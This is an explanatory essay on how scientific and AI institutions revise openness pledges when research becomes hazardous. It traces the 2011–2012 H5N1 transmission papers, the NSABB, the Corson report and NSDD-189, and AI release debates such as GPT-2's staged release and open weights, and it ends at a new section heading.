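# How institutions revisit openness pledges when research becomes hazardous

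## Openness pledges in science and AI, and what it means to change one

An openness pledge is a public promise, or a settled norm, to share research results, methods, code or model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a trained AI model behaves). Some pledges are written. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), a set of rules for hazardous biology, lists free and open communication of federally funded life-science research as a continuing goal. OpenAI promised to share its work when it was founded in 2015. Other pledges are customs that a field enforces through praise and disapproval. Each pledge rests on a release norm, the rule that a developer or field follows in deciding what to share, with whom and when.

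These promises become harder to keep when someone could use a result to do serious harm. Scientific journals and the US government faced this problem in 2011 with two papers on H5N1 bird flu, and AI developers now face it with their models.

### Why sharing counts as a duty

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) counted common ownership, which he called "communism", among the four norms that he thought held science together. He argued that scientific findings come from collaboration and so belong to the community, while the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Boyle's heirs, for example, have no say over who uses Boyle's law. Because scientists can't be recognized for work nobody has seen, they have a reason to publish out of ambition as well as duty. Merton's example of a violator was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist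 who left important discoveries unpublished. Colleagues admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but under the norm that modesty was misplaced. Merton added that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive, which leaves little room for withholding one out of caution.

Replication is a more practical reason for openness. Other scientists can test a claim only if they know how its authors reached it, but the same details are often useful to someone who wants to do harm. A committee of the US National Academies described this conflict in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). Trimming a paper's methods section would violate the norm that experimental results stay open to challenge, while leaving it whole might give important information to terrorists or to another country's weapons program.

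AI research adopted much of this ethos. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to the backlash when the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched behind a paywall, and to conferences that demand code and data from authors. They value openness for two main reasons, that it spreads the benefits of research widely and that it lets researchers build on one another's work. They also observe that practice has always fallen short of the ideal. Few AI researchers consistently publish complete, runnable systems, often for commercial or practical reasons unrelated to safety. So a developer who withholds something for safety reasons was seldom fully open before, and outsiders have to ask what the developer was actually sharing.

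Publication also cannot be undone, because readers still know a paper's method after a journal retracts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), once a developer has posted an AI model's weights for download, nobody can recall all the copies. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA language model, which the company had meant to give only to approved applicants. Meta at first fought to have the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), and in July it released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

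An editor who holds back a paper that proves harmless can print it later, but can't undo the release of a dangerous one. Withholding research can also do harm. Delay can slow work on vaccines and defenses, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that closed research may concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. Withholding may also come too late. The National Academies committee noted that by the time scientists submit a paper, they may already have shared much of its content in conference talks and conversations.

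### The vocabulary of hazardous research

Dual-use research is research that people can use for benefit or harm. An example from AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) explain in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* that GPT-2 could write news articles and stories, and that someone might have trained it further to write propaganda. Much useful science is dual-use in this loose sense, so governments needed a narrower term.

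Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the subset of life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Making the anthrax bacterium resistant to ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic used against it, would be a clear case. The word "directly" goes back to a 2012 US policy. That policy and its 2014 companion covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. The 2024 policy replaced "directly" with a test of whether the results could do harm with no modification or only a minor one.

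Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier did this when he altered H5N1 so it could spread between ferrets. Scientists do such work to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and countermeasures (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota). Much gain-of-function work is harmless, and dual-use research of concern (DURC) can include work that adds no new property to a pathogen.

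The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It no longer defines the older category of dual use research of concern (DURC). It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes together with the prospect of significant harm to society. One of the seven is reviving an extinct or eradicated agent, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "gain of function" a good deal.

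In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His simplest example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which he calls a data hazard. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to guide a capable person. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb was dangerous even without a blueprint, and a demonstration that such a bomb works shows rivals that the effort is worthwhile. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to one dangerous item among many that are already public.

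Redaction means publishing a result without the details needed to reproduce it. It can deal with what Bostrom calls a data hazard, but readers still learn that the result is possible. A conspicuous redaction may also create what he calls an attention hazard. Bostrom remarks that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal a secret may infer that the secret is valuable.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they are central to arguments about openness in AI because they capture what a model has learned, which lets people reuse the model or adapt it to new purposes. Open weights are not the same as open source. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and training methods but not the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) treats openness as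 a spectrum that depends on which components a developer makes public. The wording of a pledge matters because a company that has promised only to be "open" can withhold its data, code or weights and still say that it has kept its promise.

### The Fink report and the NSABB

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* is usually called the Fink report, after the biologist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee proposed that informed scientists and physicians review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out or, failing that, published them in full detail.

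| Experiments that would... | Illustration |
|---|---|
| make a vaccine ineffective | a smallpox virus that resists vaccination |
| confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | anthrax bacteria that survive ciprofloxacin |
| make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | a toxin gene added to a bacterium |
| make a pathogen more transmissible | easier spread within or between species |
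| alter the range of hosts a pathogen infects | an animal disease that becomes able to infect people |
| help an agent evade diagnosis or detection | a microbe altered so that standard tests miss it |
| enable the weaponization of an agent or toxin | a pathogen made stable in the environment |

The committee acknowledged that the list covered only microbial threats that seemed plausible at the time, and it expected to widen the list. Even so, the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy follow the original list closely.

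The committee divided review among several bodies. Biosafety committees at universities and companies would review research plans and pass hard cases to an expanded national committee that already reviewed gene-splicing experiments. Scientists and journals would govern themselves at the publication stage. If the government wanted to restrict the results of fundamental research, it would have to classify them. A new national board would advise everyone else.

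The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created that board as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (the committee had suggested "Biodefense" rather than "Biosecurity"). At the first meeting, on 30 June 2005, the board's members were sworn in and heard the microbiologist Ronald Atlas present the experiments of concern (NSABB, 2005).

The board can have up to 25 voting members, from fields that include microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. In 2012, the year of the H5N1 decision, it also had non-voting members from 15 federal agencies, according to NIH's *About NSABB*. Under HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012), the health secretary appointed the voting members in consultation with the heads of agencies that conduct or support life-science research, so the government chose the people who voted on the advice it received.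 Under the charter, every member also held a security clearance, so the board could discuss secret material, which most journal editors could not do.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) can only advise. Its charter, posted on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page of the same name, provides for "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" to federal departments. The board cannot classify a result, cancel a grant or order a journal to cut a paper, and its recommendations have effect only if officials, scientists or editors act on them. The NIH page lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The 2026 policy assigns the review of risky funding proposals to a separate new body and does not mention the NSABB.

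### Exception, amendment, abandonment

People speak of "changing" an openness pledge when they mean any of three acts.

An exception leaves the pledge in place but withholds one result for a reason specific to that result. OpenAI made one in February 2019, when it published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use. After criticism, it switched to staged release, which means releasing a model in steps, with time between them to look for misuse. Leins and colleagues recount that OpenAI studied the model's social effects with other organizations over nine months, found minimal evidence of misuse, and released the largest version that November.

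An amendment rewrites the pledge for all later cases while keeping sharing as the default. A developer that had promised to publish everything would amend its pledge if it adopted the wording of Google's 2019 statement, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. Google said that it generally seeks to share its research but first reviews the potential for abuse, and it listed the factors it weighs.

Once a developer abandons an openness pledge, it no longer has to justify withholding a result, and sharing becomes the choice that needs a reason.

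What an institution calls a change doesn't reliably show whether it has made an exception to its pledge, amended it or abandoned it. If a company makes an "exception" for each new model and never sets an end date, it has abandoned its pledge without saying so. A company can also amend a pledge until it is meaningless, by promising to share whatever it considers safe and letting nobody check its judgment. Critics make the opposite error when they treat a single delayed paper as the end of open science. If the institution still publishes its next harmless result without argument, the pledge is probably still in effect.

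### Legitimate and opportunistic change

Any of the three acts can be legitimate or opportunistic. A change is legitimate if those affected can inspect the reasons for it, those who gain from it do not control the process, and it remains open to revision. A change is opportunistic if its makers cite hazard to justify it but make it mainly for advantage, such as profit, secrecy or credit.

Suppose a company has promised open weights for a model that designs proteins, but its own tests suggest that the model could help someone design a toxin. Changing the pledge would be legitimate if the company sent the tests to outside biologists who had no stake in it and whom it did not choose, followed their advice to delay the release, published their reasoning without the dangerous specifics, gave vetted researchers access, and committed to a new outside review in six months.

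Suppose a second company has made the same promise. A week after a rival releases a competing model, the company declares its own weights too dangerous to release. It publishes no tests, consults nobody and sets no date for a review, while its sales staff tell investors that keeping the model closed will protect the company's lead. This change would be opportunistic even if the model did carry some risk.

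Real cases are harder to sort, partly because outsiders can examine the reasons and procedures that make a change legitimate but usually have to guess at the motive that makes one opportunistic. A change can also be neither, as when a frightened but sincere developer decides alone and explains nothing. Motives can be mixed too, since withholding a model can protect both the public and the company's revenue. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some researchers supported the decision, while others, reading the same announcement, suspected a bid for publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed building processes and institutions for publication decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse "as an excuse" for keeping advances to themselves.

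Inspection is difficult in this field because a full account of why a result is dangerous may itself be an information hazard, so someone has to see the evidence on behalf of everyone else. Leins and colleagues titled a section on this problem "Who Decides Who Decides?", and four answers have competed since the Fink report. The first is that the state should decide, through classification, and that whatever it does not classify should stay open. The second is that a board of scientific and security experts should weigh the benefits and risks of each case. The third is that binding rules should be settled before the research begins, so that nobody has to bargain over a finished result. The fourth is that the journal or developer holding the result should decide, because it knows the work best and has to answer for releasing it.

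## The H5N1 papers from September 2011 to June 2012

In the autumn of 2011 two research groups tried to publish work funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Nobody had reported sustained spread from person to person, and specialists disagreed about whether the virus could ever acquire that ability.

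Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, submitted his group's paper to *Nature*. Both groups had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal model for human influenza. Fauci (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, called ferrets the best model available but an imperfect one, because results in ferrets do not always carry over to people. The experiments therefore showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but not whether the altered viruses would spread among humans. Kawaoka's virus killed none of his ferrets, while the lethality of Fouchier's was disputed.

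No single body controlled what happened to the papers.

| Party | Power over the papers |
|---|---|
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) | could advise the government, but could not order a change |
| NIH and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS) | could consult the board, accept or reject its advice, and ask authors and journals to follow it |
| *Science* and *Nature* | decided whether to publish, when, and in what form |
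| The authors | revised the manuscripts and chose what to disclose in talks |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | could convene experts, whose conclusions bound nobody |
| Dutch government | had licensed the Rotterdam experiments, and could invoke export law |

### Earlier reviews of the research

Several bodies had examined the research before anyone wrote it up. In 2006 NIH convened a panel to set priorities for avian influenza research, and the panel called for experiments on how bird flu might come to spread between people. NIH then funded several such projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents and infections, but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface" (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*).

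Fouchier and colleagues in Rotterdam listed the approvals they had received to show that they had worked openly and after wide consultation. Outside reviewers had approved the group's bid to join a network of NIH-funded influenza centers. In 2007 the Dutch environment ministry gave the group an explicit permit to work with airborne H5N1, after its scientific advisers judged the risk to people and the environment negligible under the proposed conditions. US inspectors visited the laboratory in February 2011 and found no shortcomings in biosafety or biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse).

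The reviewers had asked whether the science was worthwhile and whether the laboratory could contain the virus. Epstein (2025) observes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that no general US policy required anyone to ask how someone might misuse the published paper. The NSABB had tried to fill that gap in 2007 by recommending federal guidelines to help researchers and institutions report risks at the earliest stage of a project, along with strategies for communicating sensitive results. According to *Scientific American*, scientists resisted the extra procedures and the recommendations were largely ignored.

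Members of the board later said someone should have caught the H5N1 work sooner. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair, pointed out that the experiments fell into at least two of the seven classes on the Fink report's list, since they changed the range of hosts a pathogen could infect and made it more transmissible. Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, argued in *H5N1* (2014) that the issue should have come up during the design, conduct and review of the research, and that a plan for communicating unexpected results should have been ready.

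### From Malta to the board

Fouchier announced his result on 12 September 2011 to an audience of hundreds at a European influenza conference in Malta. He called the virus "very dangerous" but said that scientists should do such experiments anyway. He declined to identify the exact genetic changes. According to Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September When Contagious Bird Flu Was First Announced?*, its reporter heard hardly any talk of terrorism at the meeting.

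The group had chosen to give a partial account at the conference, to inform influenza scientists and policy-makers. It discussed making the results public with the organizers, its partner laboratories and staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded the work. It submitted the manuscript at about the same time, though NIH later said both papers were submitted in October.

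Participants give different accounts of how the manuscripts then reached the NSABB. Fauci, then NIAID's director, told a Senate committee that his own staff recognized a possible dual-use problem and referred the papers to the NIH office that manages the board. Ehrlich traced the referral to the White House National Security Staff, which saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to HHS. Fouchier and colleagues mentioned that *Science* also carried out a biosecurity review. These accounts may describe different steps in the same process. In both Fauci's and Ehrlich's accounts, the request for advice came from within the government that had funded the research.

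On 12 October couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members of the board, with instructions to protect and then destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. The review was confidential, partly for security and partly because the authors and journals did not want the papers to become public early. It became news on 17 November, when National Public Radio reported it and Keim confirmed that it was under way (CIDRAP News' *H5N1 transmission experiment stirs concern* (2011)).

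### The December 2011 recommendation

When the board settled its advice on 21 November, its members unanimously opposed full publication but disagreed about what to recommend instead, Keim told the Senate the following spring (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). The majority chose redaction, under which the journals would publish only the general conclusions and people who needed the methods and other details would receive them in confidence. The board also wanted the authors to explain more fully the purpose of the research, its possible public health benefits and the safety measures they had taken.

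HHS agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors. The Rotterdam group received it on 1 December, and the public learned of it on 20 December from NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). In it, NIH also announced that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

The board had never before advised restricting a paper. In 2005 it had reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended publishing both in full. Keim later said he wished the board had had more time to decide.

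Members of the board published their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reproduces. They wrote that H5N1 had killed 59 percent of the people known to have caught it, and that it could cause a severe pandemic if it began to spread between humans without losing its virulence. They called the potential risk "of unusually high magnitude". They thought detailed papers would help some person, organization or government develop similar viruses for harmful purposes.

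The members also saw a large benefit in the research, but they attached most of it to the basic finding. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Once governments knew that it could, they could start to prepare without a published method. The members therefore concluded that a redacted paper would preserve the benefits to society while keeping the risks low. They acknowledged that scientists take pride in publishing methods that others can replicate, and that the precedent could itself do harm, but they judged that spreading the method widely would not be responsible in this case.

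Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first regarded redaction as a slippery slope, but changed his mind when the evidence persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat. Keim did not expect the details to stay secret forever. According to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he hoped to give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow time for a broader discussion, and he called the recommendation a request to postpone publication, not censorship. The board also worried that if the details came out, more laboratories might take up the work, which would make an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford (2012), in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

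### How the journals and authors responded

Both journals attached a condition. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said its response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for supplying the missing information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, recognized the motive for the advice but said influenza researchers needed the full details to protect public health. The journals held the papers while they waited, but the government never set up a system of controlled access, for legal and practical reasons.

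Albert Osterhaus, a member of the Rotterdam team, said that it had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, and by mid-December it had sent *Science* a new version. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university said that it would work with *Nature* on a manuscript that satisfied the recommendations. In February, Fouchier and colleagues objected that they had used only methods and information already in the scientific literature, and that other virologists could work out similar experiments without seeing the paper. They also wanted the definition of who needed to know to be broad enough to include the health services of every country with recent H5N1 outbreaks. They respected the advice but warned that new research, an outbreak or political events might force them to depart from it.

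On 30 December, WHO said it was "deeply concerned" about possible misuse of such research but insisted that research on the virus had to continue. It also worried about the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, an agreement of May 2011 under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive access to vaccines and other benefits in return. Fouchier had worked with a strain from Indonesia and Kawaoka with one from Vietnam, so a decision in Washington to withhold the results would affect countries that had supplied the viruses.

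### The pause in research

The board had discussed a moratorium on communicating results of this kind, but the researchers offered one on experiments. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza scientists announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) that for 60 days they would do no work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would also stop experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. The letter, printed in both *Science* and *Nature*, contained no promise to delay the two papers. Kawaoka signed it, as did Webster, who had sat on the 2006 panel.

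Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, initiated the letter, and Keim had promoted the idea of a pause. The signers wrote that they needed to explain the benefits of their research and that governments needed time to find solutions. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues had also acted out of fear that the government might stop the research (CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012)). NIH and other US agencies that conducted or funded such work promised to observe the pause. Fauci thought 60 days a reasonable start. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the NSABB, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could devise and carry out an international plan in that time.

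### The WHO consultation

On 16 and 17 February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva for a closed technical consultation. The group included people involved in the research, its oversight or its possible publication, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Most were academic flu researchers, according to Scientific American. Under tight security they read the full and redacted versions of both papers and heard Fouchier and Kawaoka present their work. WHO had asked them to leave the wider social questions aside and find practical answers about who should have access to the findings and what should happen to the altered viruses.

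The participants preferred, from a public-health perspective, that the journals publish both papers in full. They agreed that redacting the two papers was not viable, because the information was urgently needed for public health and nobody could set up a system for distributing the details fast enough. Before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of biosafety and biosecurity. They recommended keeping the viruses where they were and extending the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the conditions for further work.

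None of this bound the US government, the NSABB or the journals, but it put WHO's experts at odds with the NSABB. News reports in December had described Fouchier's virus as lethal and easily transmissible. Fouchier had clarified his data in Geneva, and on 29 February he told a public panel that the virus had not been highly lethal when ferrets caught it through coughs and sneezes, although it killed them when researchers put high doses into their lungs (CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012)). NIH asked both authors for revised manuscripts, and HHS called the board back to review them.

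### The vote of 29–30 March

This time the board met in person, on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Eighteen voting members took part, and about 60 officials, administrators and non-voting members watched. The members read the revised papers in silence for two hours and heard from both authors. They reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two hours. They also received unpublished epidemiological data and a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a new policy requiring federal agencies to review certain dual-use projects.

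NSABB's members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but "not as currently written". NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) called for several scientific clarifications first and advised against adding information that would enable someone to build a highly pathogenic virus that spreads through the air between mammals. The majority and the minority disagreed about whether Fouchier's revised paper already enabled misuse in the near term. Osterholm, who voted with the minority, later complained that the meeting had been biased toward publication, and NIH rejected the charge.

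After the vote, NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, still had to decide whether to accept the advice. The journals' editors had already begun to act on it. Campbell said *Nature* would publish as soon as possible, subject to any legal or regulatory obstacles. Alberts said the Fouchier paper needed more peer review and editing, and that the final text had to state clearly that no ferret had died after catching the virus through the air. *Science* also planned to consult the Dutch government, which was considering whether it could use export controls to block publication (CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012)).

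### Publication and the end of the pause

On 20 April, Collins announced in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012) that he and Sebelius agreed with the board and had told the journals so. The National Academies' timeline dates Kawaoka's paper to 2 May and Fouchier's to 22 June, about nine months after the talk in Malta. Both papers appeared with their methods and data, after revisions that explained the benefits and safety precautions more fully.

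The pause outlasted the dispute over publication. Its 60 days ran out in March, but the researchers had agreed to extend it, as the Geneva group recommended, while governments reviewed their safety rules. In October 2012 its three initiators called for an end to it in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012). They argued that some countries had settled the conditions for such work and that it was unreasonable to wait for the rest. The Dutch advisers had reaffirmed the precautions in the original permit, while Canada required its highest level of containment.

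Forty scientists declared the moratorium over on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. They supported resuming work only in countries that had dealt with the safety questions, which the United States and Japan had not yet done. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also noted the lack of an independent analysis (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)).

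Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his research that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for the US agencies to finish their guidelines, and HHS issued its rules for funding such experiments on 21 February.

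## The view that results stay open unless the state classifies them

The US government never classified either paper in the H5N1 dispute. It asked two journals to leave out the methods, and scientists and editors spent months deciding what to do about this nonbinding request. People who hold the first of the four views think a government should never put researchers in that position. They think the state should classify a result under the law, and answer for the decision, if the result is too dangerous to share, and that researchers may otherwise publish it.

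### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The American form of this rule came out of the Cold War. By the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons with American research. Export controls required people to get approval before sharing certain technical data with a foreigner, even in conversation, and researchers could not tell how much ordinary science the controls covered. Writing for the American Institute of Physics in 1983, Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, partly blamed this confusion for the withdrawal of several papers from an optics meeting in Tucson.

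Corson had just chaired a panel that studied the problem for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had done damage. But nobody could show the panel a documented case of a critical loss coming directly from open scientific communication. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more of the harm.

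The panel wanted the vast majority of university research to stay free of restrictions, and it wanted the government to classify the rare exceptions. It also left a narrow "gray area" in which the government could restrict unclassified work, provided that the technology met all of four conditions:

- it was developing rapidly and would soon reach practical use;
- it had direct military applications, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
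- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or any other friendly source had equally secure controls.

Even then, the government could restrict the work only through a written agreement with the university. An agency might bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project, or take 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but it could not veto publication.

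Three years later the Reagan administration dropped the gray area. Its National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. Before making an award, the funding agency decides whether to classify the work, and it reviews its grants periodically afterwards. For unclassified work, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of the research, except as US statutes provide.

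AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* reports that physicists who had fought for the policy welcomed it as a milestone. But according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the directive and its accompanying memorandum left a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The exception for statutes was certainly wide, since it also covered export-control law.

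The policy has nonetheless lasted. The government reaffirmed it in November 2001, and JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, endorsed it again in 2024. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the panel opposed broad controls on sensitive fields and preferred to address risks project by project.

### What the rule protects researchers from

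A scientist who depends on grants will find it hard to refuse an informal request from the agency that awards them. NSDD-189 was meant to prevent such requests by requiring the agency either to classify the work or leave it alone. Agencies did not always comply. *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a report by a task force of two university associations, AAU and COGR, describes a significant increase in awards that limited publication or the employment of foreign researchers without prior approval.

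Vague rules can have the same effect as a ban, because cautious researchers will avoid anything the rules might cover. The Corson panel found that the government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages and mixed specific hardware with generic descriptions. Part of the list was classified, so some of the people it concerned could not read it. When the government classifies a project, researchers at least know that it is secret, and they can turn down the grant if the decision comes first.

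The rule also addresses officials' incentive to restrict too much. An official who clears a paper that later helps an enemy can expect blame, but nobody will trace a late vaccine back to a paper the same official held up. Having to classify a project discourages an agency from restricting it. Most universities will not do classified work, or will do it only off campus, so the agency may lose the people best able to carry out the project. The National Academies panel wanted the government to record and count every gray-area restriction, which agencies could impose more easily.

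### Openness as a source of security

Besides those arguments about the abuse of power, the Corson panel believed that openness made the country safer, a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security by secrecy. It reasoned that American industry could turn new findings into technology faster than the Soviet Union could, so the United States would stay ahead even if both sides read the same journals. The panel's favorite example was the transistor. Free circulation of information about it in the early 1950s stimulated the American electronics and computer industries and helped them gain their lead.

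The panel also argued that secrecy eventually fails, because information leaks and other people make the same discovery. It gave the example of the atomic bomb, whose nature trained scientists could have guessed at in an informed way once the United States had used it, even if spies had not stolen its secrets. The panel thought the most important fact about a technology was probably its existence, which a government can seldom hide.

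Openness also exposes research to critics the researchers did not choose. The panel argued that only open review could catch "logical errors, wrong paths, and unsupportable interpretations of data". The H5N1 case gives this some support, because early reports that Fouchier's virus was lethal stood for months while very few people could read the manuscript.

In biology, people defending against a disease often need the same details as someone trying to spread it. Fouchier wanted laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks to know which mutations to look for, so that those countries could stamp out an outbreak aggressively if the mutations appeared in birds. He doubted that terrorists would use his method when easier ones existed, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The Congressional Research Service (2006) had reported that defenders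 of selective classification also thought published research was of limited use to terrorist groups, and that new restrictions would only slow science.

These arguments are weaker for bird flu than they were for microelectronics. The panel accepted the risk of openness because the United States could outpace a rival state. A country cannot outpace a pandemic in that way, and a small group that wants to start one has no need to keep up with American industry. The rediscovery argument is also weaker than it seems. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons that way, all of them publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers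 instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### The case for open AI research

Supporters of open weights make much the same case. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

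Since then the argument for wide access has grown stronger. *Beyond the Binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a comparable open model will appear within a year or so anyway, a developer that withholds its weights does little more than delay access. By 2025 open models had support in government too. A senior White House adviser spoke in favor of American leadership in open-weight AI, and 64 signatories to the declaration of that year's Paris summit endorsed open-source AI for the public.

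The sharpest recent dispute concerns research rather than model weights. According to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trump administration asked the leading laboratories to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption after AI systems made unexpectedly fast progress on it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did so. The 1985 directive was meant to protect universities from private requests like this one, which had no public standard or end date.

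Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, defended such research that same week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She argued that people trust an encryption system because it has survived years of open attack, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In her view, nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, added that limits on the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

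Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field. Her position is more moderate than the rule in NSDD-189. She wants closer coordination between laboratories and security agencies, and she accepts that a discoverer should hold back a finding that threatens systems in use while others assess and repair them. She objects to slowing discovery itself. A pause would not hold back a rival that can do the mathematics alone, but it would hold back one that relies on stealing results. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the laboratories' work.

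### The Dutch export licence

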